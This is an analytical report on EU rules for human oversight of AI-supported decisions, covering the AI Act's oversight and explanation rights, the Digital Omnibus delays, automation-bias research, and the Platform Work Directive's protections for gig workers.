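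The caseworker can also decline to use the system in a particular situation, but she has no say over whether the agency buys it, renews the contract or extends it to other benefits. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors the EU's own institutions, gives a British example of oversight without such authority. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The EDPS adds that operators may hesitate to override a system even when allowed to, because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right.

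### The route out of high-risk status

These duties apply only to high-risk systems, and Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that a system used for an Annex III purpose is not high-risk if the provider considers that it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* lists four conditions, any one of which is enough. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, do preparatory work for an assessment, or detect patterns in past decisions. A system that detects such patterns must not be meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. A system that profiles people is always high-risk.

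The ranking system scores people from their personal data, so it almost certainly profiles them, which means the company can't use this route. The company might succeed with a tool that summarises each claimant's file for the caseworker, by arguing that summarising is preparatory work and evaluates nobody. Yet if the caseworker relies on a summary that leaves out a doctor's letter, the omission may decide the claim, and nobody would have had a duty under Article 14 or 26 to oversee the tool.

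In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise the exception in Article 6(3) because even a tool that only supports a human decision can end up determining it if the human relies on it too much. They also object that providers assess for themselves whether the exception applies, that no authority reviews this assessment beforehand, and that the conditions set no standards for what the human decision-maker has to do. They suggest that providers should have to check their safeguards against automation bias before they can use the exception.

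A provider who uses the exception must document the assessment and register the system in an EU database. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus kept the registration duty but reduced the information providers must publish, which will make these systems harder to track across countries. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification in May 2026, and the final version is due by August 2027. The guidelines could narrow the exception considerably or leave its scope largely up to providers.

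### Do overseers catch the errors?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen relied on officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. Green compared these approaches with research on how people work with algorithms and concluded that people could not reliably do what any of the three required.

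People sometimes trusted algorithms too much and sometimes overrode them wrongly. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which led to more detention. Explanations did not reliably help, and sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it.

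Green also argues that oversight rules can do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable. In *Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about the errors and biases of a tool that predicted reoffending. It still let judges use the tool in sentencing, provided they kept their discretion and the score did not determine the sentence. Green replies that the score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the court's original worry still applies. Green concludes that if policymakers don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it.

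Oversight can also shift blame from the people who choose a system to the people who use it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed poor investigative work and the department disciplined the officers involved. The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they hadn't chosen to buy a system with that record.

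Much of the evidence Green cites comes from criminal justice and from laboratory tasks with fairly simple predictive tools. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied human oversight among professionals in two fields that the AI Act covers. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), they recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants performed in an arithmetic task or a lending game.

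One group of 460 people decided alone. Another 474 received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received them from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told people in the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair and the generic model equally often. Those who decided without a model somewhat favoured women. With the fair model that preference disappeared, and with the generic model it turned into discrimination against women. This happened even though the professionals didn't follow the models very closely. When a model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the participants as averse to algorithms rather than prone to automation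 bias. A discriminatory system can affect the overall result even if its overseers often depart from its recommendations, because small influences on many decisions add up.

In follow-up interviews, 13 volunteers saw their role as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether their decisions turned out well. In a January 2025 summary of the study, the European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination".

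*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found a larger effect in an American study of recruitment. Its 528 participants completed 1,526 screening exercises for 16 occupations. In each exercise, they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. The competing candidates were similarly qualified, and their names and memberships signalled their race. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, they chose that group up to 90 per cent of the time. The recommendations sometimes swayed even participants who thought them poor or unimportant to their decision.

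The study design probably exaggerates how easily a recruiter would follow bad advice. The candidates were so evenly matched that participants lost little by following the AI, and a real recruiter might resist a recommendation of someone plainly worse. But many real shortlists also include evenly matched candidates, and a reviewer has the least reason to object to a biased recommendation when choosing between them.

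Expertise doesn't solve the problem either. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

Oversight rules may become harder to sustain as AI improves. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which humans and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. Adding a human lowered performance where the AI was better than the humans, while the combination brought gains where it wasn't. As its system improves, the benefits agency may be able to show that its reviewers make decisions *less* accurate. That would be a respectable argument for giving them less to do, and the competitive pressure described in the gradual disempowerment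 argument would add to the agency's reasons for doing so. But average accuracy isn't enough to decide the question, because a reviewer may lower accuracy slightly in ordinary cases and still prevent a rare disaster.

### A duty to be aware of automation bias

Article 14 is, Laux and Ruschemeier believe, the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. They doubt that it puts the duty in the right place. It requires the provider to enable overseers to stay aware of the bias. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload, training and working conditions, which also influence how much overseers rely on the system. Article 26 does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it should still require deployers to address the causes they control, because overseers can hardly have the "necessary" training and support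 otherwise.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that an on-screen warning against relying too much on the system doesn't satisfy Article 14 if it changes nothing, because the article requires oversight to be effective. But a regulator would find it hard to prove that a warning had failed. A caseworker who wrongly refuses a claim that the system flagged may have relied on it too much or just made a mistake, so the regulator would need many decisions to show a pattern. Re-running an agency's decisions as an experiment would be slow and expensive. The most practical evidence is probably an expert's review of the records, including timestamps that show how quickly staff approved each case.

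Regulators also need to know what the right decisions would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a recruitment system whose provider treats the results as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's. The overseer might reasonably think that a difference of one person among twenty is no evidence of unfairness, while a court applying EU discrimination law would look at the context as well as the percentage. If they disagree about whether the outcome was unfair, they can't easily agree on whether the overseer should have corrected it.

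Warnings can also make overseers distrust the system so much that they reject sound recommendations, which harms the people affected. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that will accompany the Act to refer to current research on all the relevant biases. They write that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias would be the "gold standard", but they expect lawmakers to be reluctant to accept the expense.

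Complying with the AI Act does not settle the GDPR question either. The agency could train its caseworkers, warn them about automation bias and give them full authority, and its refusals might still count as solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. After *SCHUFA*, the test is whether the score determines the outcome in practice. The two laws are more effective together here, because a regulator who can't prove a breach of Article 14 of the AI Act may still be able to show that the caseworkers almost never depart from the score.

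### When oversight works

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, think it would be a mistake to give up on oversight because much of it works badly. They point to studies in which people did catch a system's errors. One of these concerned child welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes, as Green also acknowledges. The more useful task, on this view, is to say when a person can oversee a system effectively. Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions:

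- *Causal power*: the overseer can actually change what the system does or what follows from it.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy.
- *Self-control*: she can pay attention, make a decision and carry it out.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk, and no conflicting goal gets in the way.

Article 14 gives the overseer causal power by letting her override and stop the system, and epistemic access by requiring that she be able to understand the system and interpret its output. But Sterz and colleagues find little in the Act that corresponds to fitting intentions. In their example, a recruitment manager must fill posts with the best candidates and also correct unfair rankings. These duties conflict if the only remedy is to interview people who look less suitable. Gaudeul's interviews suggest that the manager would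 usually put the employer's goals first. A caseworker whose manager wants fewer wrongful payments faces much the same conflict.

The benefits agency could do much to meet these conditions. It could have caseworkers record a provisional view of each claim before they see the score, which can reduce the score's influence on their judgement. It could also give them enough time for each file and tell them later which decisions proved wrong. Requiring caseworkers to justify their decisions may make them more attentive, but if they must write a report only when they disagree with the system, they may stop disagreeing. Article 14 permits all of these measures but doesn't list them, though a demanding regulator could treat some of them as part of "effective" oversight.

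Green accepts that oversight can be improved by design and says that how much is an open empirical question, but doubts that better design could fully solve the problem. Organisations adopt a system because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. It can also be harder to judge a prediction than to make one.

Some of the most promising designs also leave people with less to do. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the machine proposes a set of answers that very probably includes the right one. A person chooses when the set contains several answers, and the decision is automatic when it contains only one. For some tasks, this method produces more accurate decisions than a person choosing without the set. But as the model becomes more confident, fewer cases reach a person. Oversight can therefore improve in the sense of Article 14, which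 is about reducing risk, even as people delegate more decisions to the machine.

### How much control the agency and the public keep

Laux and Ruschemeier cite a Commission estimate that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, so most delegation to AI happens without any duty of oversight. The low share isn't a flaw in a product safety law, since the high-risk systems include many that can seriously harm individuals. But Article 22 doesn't cover a ministry that drafts benefit rules with AI, and the AI Act may not require the ministry to designate an overseer either.

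The AI Act's duty of human oversight mainly gives one employee power over one output. The duty to suspend a risky system goes further because it can halt a practice for everyone. But the agency using the system must first have reason to believe there is a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the software works well, the public's wish not to depend on it is no ground for suspension.

Green proposes that before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency should have to explain in writing why it is appropriate and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency would then publish the explanation and wait for democratic review and approval. Residents could argue about whether the agency should rank claims by suspicion at all, which no caseworker can decide. But approval would come before the system was in use. Ten years later, the agency might have no practical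 way to withdraw the system, unless the reviewers had also asked how the agency would manage without it.

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 apply to each system separately, so neither article limits how much work an organisation may hand over to AI systems. As with Article 22, the number of people the agency still needs depends on how long each review takes, which the agency largely controls.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

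Political pressure reached these rules before they applied to anyone. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 as part of a drive for simpler rules and greater competitiveness. Parliament and the Council agreed on a text in May 2026, formally adopted it in June and brought it into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* sets out the new dates:

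| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as benefits, credit and recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law regulates | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay happened because the bodies drafting the technical standards were late, and without those standards companies would have had to comply with vague requirements like "effective" oversight. The Future of Privacy Forum also notes that the amendments did not change the Act's core obligations. EDRi, however, objects that lawmakers reopened key parts of the Act before those parts had started to apply, and it calls parts of the deregulation highly dangerous.

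The Omnibus delays Article 14 and, for products, may eventually limit it too. A new provision, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the Commission limit several of the high-risk requirements, including human oversight, but only where other product legislation protects people at least as well. The Commission must specify the details by August 2027.

The Omnibus also softened Article 4, on AI literacy. Since February 2025 it had required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI know enough about it. They now have to "support the development" of that knowledge, and need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The separate training requirement for overseers of high-risk systems remains, but it does not cover a tool that has left the high-risk category, such as the file summariser.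 For such a tool, Article 4, which applies to all AI systems, is one of the few provisions on its user's competence.

So far, the oversight duty has kept its wording but will start sixteen months later, and the registration duty under Article 6(3) remains in weaker form. These changes are less damaging to Jedlička's view that societies push back than a repeal would have been. But the delay can do harm that the duties won't undo once they apply. An agency that installed its ranking system in 2026 can run it without these duties until December 2027, and may have lost its experienced caseworkers by the time Article 26 requires competent overseers.

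## The AI Act's right to an explanation

The GDPR's right to an explanation may not help applicants who are turned down by a person using AI. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills that gap, because it also covers decisions that people make based on a high-risk system's output. Neither the Commission's draft nor the Council's position contained such a right, and Parliament added it in June 2023, according to *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry. Wendehorst and Dorffner call it the Act's only individual right in the strict sense.

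### Who can ask for an explanation

Under the current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer for an explanation if:

- the deployer made a decision about them on the basis of a high-risk system's output
- the system is high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, other than critical infrastructure
- the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way
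- they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights

The first condition is the main difference from Article 22 of the GDPR. After *SCHUFA*, Article 22 covers a loan refusal made automatically by software and one signed by a loan officer who nearly always follows the score. Article 22 probably doesn't cover a refusal by an officer who weighs the score against payslips and a conversation with the applicant, and who would have approved the loan but for the score. Article 86 probably does cover that refusal.

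Some doubt remains about the scope of Article 86 because recital 171 of the Act describes decisions based "mainly" on a system's output. A bank could argue that the right doesn't apply because its score is only one input among several. Wendehorst and Dorffner reply that lawmakers can't have meant to create a right that adds nothing to Article 22 of the GDPR, so Article 86 must cover any use of a system that could substantially influence the result. Their argument is helped by the fact that recitals aren't binding.

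The second condition excludes AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. It also excludes most tools that a provider has taken out of the high-risk category under Article 6(3), such as the program that summarises benefit claimants' files. Wendehorst and Dorffner accept this but argue that a deployer can't avoid explaining itself by claiming it used a high-risk system only for a minor task.

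The last condition depends on the person's own view, so a refused applicant doesn't have to prove that the refusal violated her rights. But someone who got what they wanted can't use Article 86. Wendehorst and Dorffner report that most legal scholars think even a legal effect must be negative to qualify.

Article 86(2) allows EU or national law to restrict the right or make exceptions to it. The paragraph lists no permitted reasons and requires only that national exceptions comply with EU law. Under paragraph 3, Article 86 applies only to the extent that no other EU law provides the same right.

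### Can anyone use it yet?

The AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, except for the parts given other dates in Article 113, which is reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, isn't one of those parts, so the right to an explanation formally applies already. But Article 86 relies on the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, and the Digital Omnibus postponed the sections containing that rule (sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III).

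An applicant could argue that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, and that anyone can check whether credit scoring is on the list. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes the opposing view that, in practice, the right follows the high-risk timetable and so begins on 2 December 2027.

Article 111(2), as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives stronger support to the later date. For high-risk systems already on the market before the Chapter III rules start, the whole Act, including Article 86, applies to operators only if the system's design changes significantly on or after the date those rules start. "Operators" include deployers under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Every credit model that banks use today was on the market before December 2027,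 so on this reading no bank yet owes anyone an explanation under Article 86. A court could disagree, so a refused applicant can cite the article but can't be sure of succeeding. She has a stronger claim under the GDPR if the decision was solely automated.

| Rule or system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Articles 85 and 86, on complaints and explanations | 2 August 2026, on paper |
| Classification of Annex III systems, and the duty to tell people about their use | 2 December 2027 |
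| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older high-risk systems | Only after a significant design change |

The last row could matter for years. Under recital 39 of the amending regulation, a provider that lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without new obligations as long as the design doesn't change. A private bank could keep using such a model indefinitely without having to give explanations under Article 86. Banks will probably want better models before long, but the rule gives them a reason to keep the old ones. The rule may also give the benefits agency that installed its ranking system in 2026 until August 2030, rather than December 2027, to comply with the oversight duties.

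People also need to know that a deployer used AI before they can ask for an explanation. Article 26(11) will require deployers to tell people when a high-risk Annex III system makes or supports a decision about them, but the Omnibus has postponed this duty too. Wendehorst and Dorffner note that many people will learn of the system only through this notice.

### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies for a consumer loan of 10,000 euros in 2028. The bank's new model scores her 46 out of 100. A loan officer with the power to approve any application reads her file and refuses the loan. She asks the bank why.

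It isn't clear which law she should rely on. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) argues that Article 86 doesn't apply to credit scoring, because the EU's Consumer Credit Directive already gives borrowers a right to an explanation. Article 18(8) of that directive covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. The explanation must include the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision.

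*The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual for Austrian consumers from the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center, treats the similar overlap with the GDPR as unresolved and advises people to claim both rights in the same letter. The same approach seems sensible for the directive. The words "only to the extent" suggest that Article 86 still covers anything the other law leaves out, such as how the officer used the score. Article 86 would cover more in areas without a comparable law, such as university admissions.

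Article 86 requires "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The manual, which isn't binding, reads this fairly generously. On its reading, the bank should tell her:

- the main reasons for the refusal and the data about her that it used
- how heavily the main factors counted
- roughly how the system works
- how much the score contributed, whether the officer could depart from it, and whether she did
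- what the refusal means for the applicant, for instance for her creditworthiness

The answer should be free, easy to understand and sent within a month, though the Act sets no deadline. The bank might write that her existing debts counted most against her, that she had been in her job for only eight months, and that the officer saw no reason to depart from the score. She could then reply that she paid off one of those debts in March.

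The bank doesn't have to give her the model's code. Nothing in Article 86 requires it to tell her any of the following either:

- why it automated its lending, or who decided to
- how refusals changed across all applicants after it introduced the model
- how many loan officers it still employs, and whether they could assess applications without the model
- whether other banks use the same model

The bank may also know less about the model than the company that built it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) cites Article 13 of the Act, which requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output. If the provider's documentation is poor, the bank's explanation will probably be poor too.

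Górski thinks even a good technical explanation would be inadequate. It might show the applicant how much each factor contributed to the score, or what change in her data would have reversed the result. This describes how the model reached its output, but gives no legal or social reason why the bank should have used those factors. Górski wants the right to include such a justification.

For consumer loans, a justification would have to meet a legal standard. The Consumer Credit Directive limits the assessment to relevant and accurate information about a person's finances that is necessary and proportionate to the loan. A bank that counted an applicant's postcode against her would have to defend its use of postcodes, and if the defence failed, it would fail for every applicant. Explaining one decision would then come much closer to arguing about the bank's rule. But Article 86 mentions only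 the system's role and the main elements of the decision, so a court would have to read it broadly to require a justification.

### From an explanation to a complaint

If the bank doesn't answer, the applicant can complain to the national market surveillance authority under Article 85, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*. Any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act can also complain, even if the infringement didn't affect them. The authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work, but Article 85 doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision. Wendehorst and Dorffner doubt that this right to complain should be called a remedy.

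They also note that the Act's list of fines doesn't cover breaches of Article 86. Member states must still provide effective penalties, but they have wide discretion and could choose warnings or other non-monetary measures. A deployer that fails to tell people about a high-risk system faces a fine from the Act's list, so it may risk a greater penalty by hiding the system than by explaining it badly.

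The European Commission's AI Office has an online complaint form for the systems it alone supervises, such as those built into the largest online platforms. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that complainants must identify themselves and that complaints about other systems go to national authorities. The applicant would need a working authority in her own country, but the Future of Privacy Forum found in 2026 that several member states still hadn't appointed all of their authorities.

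BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) makes the best case that explanations can help more people than the one who asks. BEUC, which represents more than 40 national consumer organisations, proposes that a consumer first obtain an explanation under Article 86, then complain under Article 85 if the explanation suggests that the deployer broke the law. It might reveal, for example, that nobody effectively oversaw the system. Authorities would receive better-supported complaints, and companies that expected to disclose their criteria would have a reason to drop unfair ones.

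BEUC wants the EU to issue guidelines under which deployers would explain significant decisions without being asked. A deployer that thought it owed no explanation would have to explain why within a short, fixed time. Removing the need for a request would make the biggest difference, because most people won't write to their bank to ask for an explanation. But Article 86 gives people a right to *obtain* an explanation, and guidelines can't easily turn that into a duty to send everybody one. BEUC accepts that new legislation may be necessary if guidelines don't work.

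Its proposal also depends on explanations that contain much more than people may get. A borrower who is refused a loan and learns that her debts counted most can't tell from this whether the provider trained the model on biased data. BEUC argues that an explanation must be detailed enough to reveal such infringements, and relies on the Court of Justice's reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet* that people need information to exercise their rights. Recital 171 partly supports this, since it describes the explanation as a basis for exercising rights.

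### Could many explanations reveal a pattern?

Suppose the bank refuses 20,000 applicants in a year, 1 per cent of them ask for an explanation, and all 200 send the answers to a consumer organisation.

The organisation could learn a lot about which factors the model uses. In Górski's example, an applicant learns from an explanation that he would have got the loan if he had been 50 or younger. One such explanation is enough to show that age can decide a case, and a hundred would show that this happens often.

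Indirect discrimination is harder to find. If the model uses postcodes and people from an ethnic minority live mostly in certain areas, the organisation would need to compare refusal rates between groups. That requires data on successful applicants, who have no right to an explanation because the decision didn't harm them. The 200 people who wrote to the bank are also unlikely to be typical of everyone it refused.

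The same problem affects evidence about human control. If a loan officer overrides a low score and approves the loan, the applicant has no refusal to ask about, so the organisation would not see that case. All 200 answers might therefore report that the officer followed the score, even if officers sometimes override it. The organisation couldn't use these answers to calculate how often officers disagree with the model.

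Górski distinguishes *local* explanations, which concern one case, from *global* ones, which describe how a system works across all cases. Article 86 provides local explanations, but an authority may be able to learn how the system works across cases. Under Article 77, as the Omnibus amended it, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights can request documentation kept under the Act if they need it for their work. They request it through the market surveillance authority, which can demand it from the provider or deployer. Two hundred similar explanations could give an equality body good grounds for a request, though the documentation may not include the bank's full record of approvals and refusals.

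### What the right does for collective control

Article 86 covers many decisions in which a person takes a real part, and much delegation to AI will take that form. But it applies only to decisions about a particular person in one of the listed areas, so, like Article 22, it doesn't cover a ministry's use of AI to draft benefit rules.

Even where the right applies, it doesn't let the applicant change the decision. Article 86 doesn't entitle her to a second review, although Article 22 of the GDPR does under its contract and consent exceptions. To get the decision changed, she has to find another law that the bank has broken. If a complaint leads an authority to find a breach, the authority may be able to correct the system for everyone, but a lawful model that the public dislikes would stay in use.

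Article 86 also doesn't limit how much work the bank delegates. It doesn't require a person to write the explanation, so the bank could use one AI system to assess applications and another to draft the letters. The bank could send an accurate explanation to all 20,000 refused applicants without employing anyone who could assess a loan unaided.

This makes the right easy to comply with, which may help it survive. Automated explanations, unlike human checks, should become less of a burden as AI improves, so companies under competitive pressure have less reason to lobby against them. The Omnibus left the wording of Articles 85 and 86 unchanged. BEUC says it successfully campaigned for the right, which supports Jedlička's view that societies push back.

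National parliaments can still narrow the right through paragraph 2 without amending the AI Act. Companies could also weaken it by sending explanations that are easy to read but inaccurate. A language model can write a plausible account of a loan refusal that has little to do with how the credit model reached its score. The applicant would have no way to tell that the account was wrong, and a bank that had lost its experienced loan officers might not either.

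## Provisions that give workers and consumers a collective role

People who are refused loans can pool the explanations they receive, but they still learn little about how the bank's model treats everyone else. A trade union or consumer organisation could learn more if the law entitled it to information about the whole system, and could achieve more if the law also gave it a say in how the system works. In EU law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, goes furthest in this direction. It regulates companies such as Uber and Deliveroo that organise people's work through an app. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), a Human Rights Watch analysis, reports that about 43 million people in the EU work this way.

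On these platforms, software does much of what a dispatcher or shift manager used to do. It assigns jobs, sets pay and rates performance. The directive covers systems that make or support significant decisions about workers, so a platform can't avoid most of its duties by adding a person to the process.

### Decisions about a worker's account

Article 10(5) of the directive requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. The rule protects self-employed people as well as employees, and unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it has no exception for contracts or consent. Software makes enough mistakes in these decisions to justify the rule. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, which Simet and Bacciarelli cite, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. The platforms later cleared nearly half of those workers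 of wrongdoing.

However, the rule requires little human work. A platform with 100,000 couriers that suspends 2 per cent of them each year makes 2,000 suspension decisions. If each takes half an hour, one employee could handle them all in about 1,000 hours, well under a full-time year. The software would still make millions of decisions about who gets which order and for how much. Article 10(5) also doesn't specify how carefully the person must consider each case.

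Article 10(2) partly makes up for this. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their automated decisions and evaluate the effects. These people need the competence, training and authority to override the system, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. The AI Act lacks this protection, though fear of the consequences is one reason overseers hesitate to overrule a system.

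Article 11 gives workers the right to an explanation of any decision that an automated decision-making system takes or supports, and to a contact person with whom they can discuss it. If the platform suspends an account or refuses to pay for work, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Workers, or representatives acting on their behalf, can then ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, if appropriate by modifying the system or ending its use.

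That is much more than a refused borrower gets under Article 86 of the AI Act, which includes no right to a review. But Article 11 excludes self-employed people who count as "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation on online platforms. That regulation has weaker rules on giving reasons.

### What workers' representatives can do

Suppose a courier platform plans to offer its best-paid orders first to couriers who rarely refuse one. Article 9 requires the platform to tell workers' representatives the system's main parameters, and how much each one counts, before introducing it. In Górski's terms, this is a global explanation. The representatives learn the rule before it affects anybody, without having to reconstruct it from hundreds of individual letters.

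Article 13 also requires the platform to consult them before it decides to introduce such a system or substantially change its use. They can bring in an expert, and the platform must pay the reasonable costs if it has more than 250 workers in the country. The expert might point out that the new rule penalises couriers who turn down dangerous trips. This is a realistic concern, since drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they had accepted unsafe rides to protect their ratings.

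Consultation here means an exchange of views and a dialogue between the employer and the employees' representatives, as defined in a 2002 EU directive. The platform must hear objections and respond to them, but it can then introduce the system anyway.

The representatives have more leverage once the system is running. At least every two years, the platform must involve them in evaluating how its automated decisions affect workers. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or an infringement of someone's rights, the platform must take the necessary steps, again including changing or withdrawing the system where appropriate. If it found that women receive fewer well-paid orders because they refuse more late-night ones than men do, the representatives would have a strong argument for changing the rule for everybody.

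If the couriers want a human dispatcher back, the evaluation gives them no enforceable right to one. The platform also carries out the evaluation itself, and the directive doesn't define "involvement", which could mean joint control of the method or one meeting about a finished draft.

The couriers' collective rights depend on whether they count as employees. Article 15 lets representatives of self-employed people get information about the systems and the results of evaluations, and request reviews, but gives them no right to be consulted or to take part in the evaluation. The directive therefore makes it easier to establish employee status. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes an employment relationship unless the platform proves otherwise. Couriers who gain employee status get a say through their representatives, as well as sick pay and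 a minimum wage.

Other articles protect workers' ability to organise. Platforms must provide a private channel through which workers can contact each other and their representatives, and must not monitor it. They also may not process personal data to predict whether someone will join a union or strike. A ruling against Deliveroo shows why these protections matter. Simet and Bacciarelli report that a court in Bologna found in 2020 that the company's system had unlawfully cut workers' access to shifts when they missed work, even if they were sick or on strike. The system therefore penalised striking, a clear form of explicit influence, without any manager deciding to punish the strikers.

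National law can go further. In Germany, an elected works council has a right of co-determination over technical devices that monitor employees' behaviour or performance. An employer who can't reach agreement with the council must go to a conciliation board before using the device, so the council can block a system at least until the board decides. But this right depends on monitoring, which delegation to AI may not involve. In January 2024, a Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to block ChatGPT at a company where staff used it through their own accounts. The court's reason was that the employer couldn't see what they did with it.

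### Four countries on time

Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026), an article on the Hungarian news site 444. About ten others had finished consulting employers and unions or had published work plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive into effect, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers.

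Germany was further behind. In late September, Eurofound (2026), the EU agency that studies working conditions, recorded that the government had published no draft. The chamber representing the German states had asked for a bill three days earlier. France's labour minister had also said that France would miss the deadline.

Because a directive is addressed to governments, couriers in the other 23 countries normally can't enforce it against a private platform until it is part of national law, although courts should interpret existing law in line with it where they can. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany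 34 million euros in 2025 for adopting a directive on whistleblowers late.

Laws passed late may also be worse. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, reports unions' warnings that some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws. Article 26 forbids governments from using the directive as a reason to lower the protection that platform workers already have.

### How drivers combined their individual rights

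Before the directive, several groups coordinated drivers' use of the GDPR, whose rights belong to individuals. The British App Drivers & Couriers Union and Worker Info Exchange, which helps workers obtain their data, supported drivers who took Uber and its competitor Ola to court in Amsterdam. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases on 4 April 2023.

In one case, WageIndicator's *April 2023* recounts, drivers lost significant income after Uber closed their accounts for alleged fraud, and they asked for information about the personal data behind the decision. In the second case, according to WageIndicator, drivers wanted to know how Uber matched them with passengers, set fares in advance and calculated their average ratings. The case against Ola concerned its "fraud probability score", its "earning profile" of each driver and its allocation of rides. WageIndicator adds that the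 Ola drivers also asked for some of their data in a portable form that they could take elsewhere.

Uber replied that specially trained staff had reviewed the accounts before closing them. A meaningful review would have taken the closures outside Article 22, but the court found that the human reviews were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound (2023), and it didn't accept trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions. The drivers had won a right to meaningful information about the logic of the systems used for matching, fraud detection and dynamic pricing, according to *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court’s Uber & Ola rulings*, an event notice from IViR, the University of Amsterdam's information law institute.

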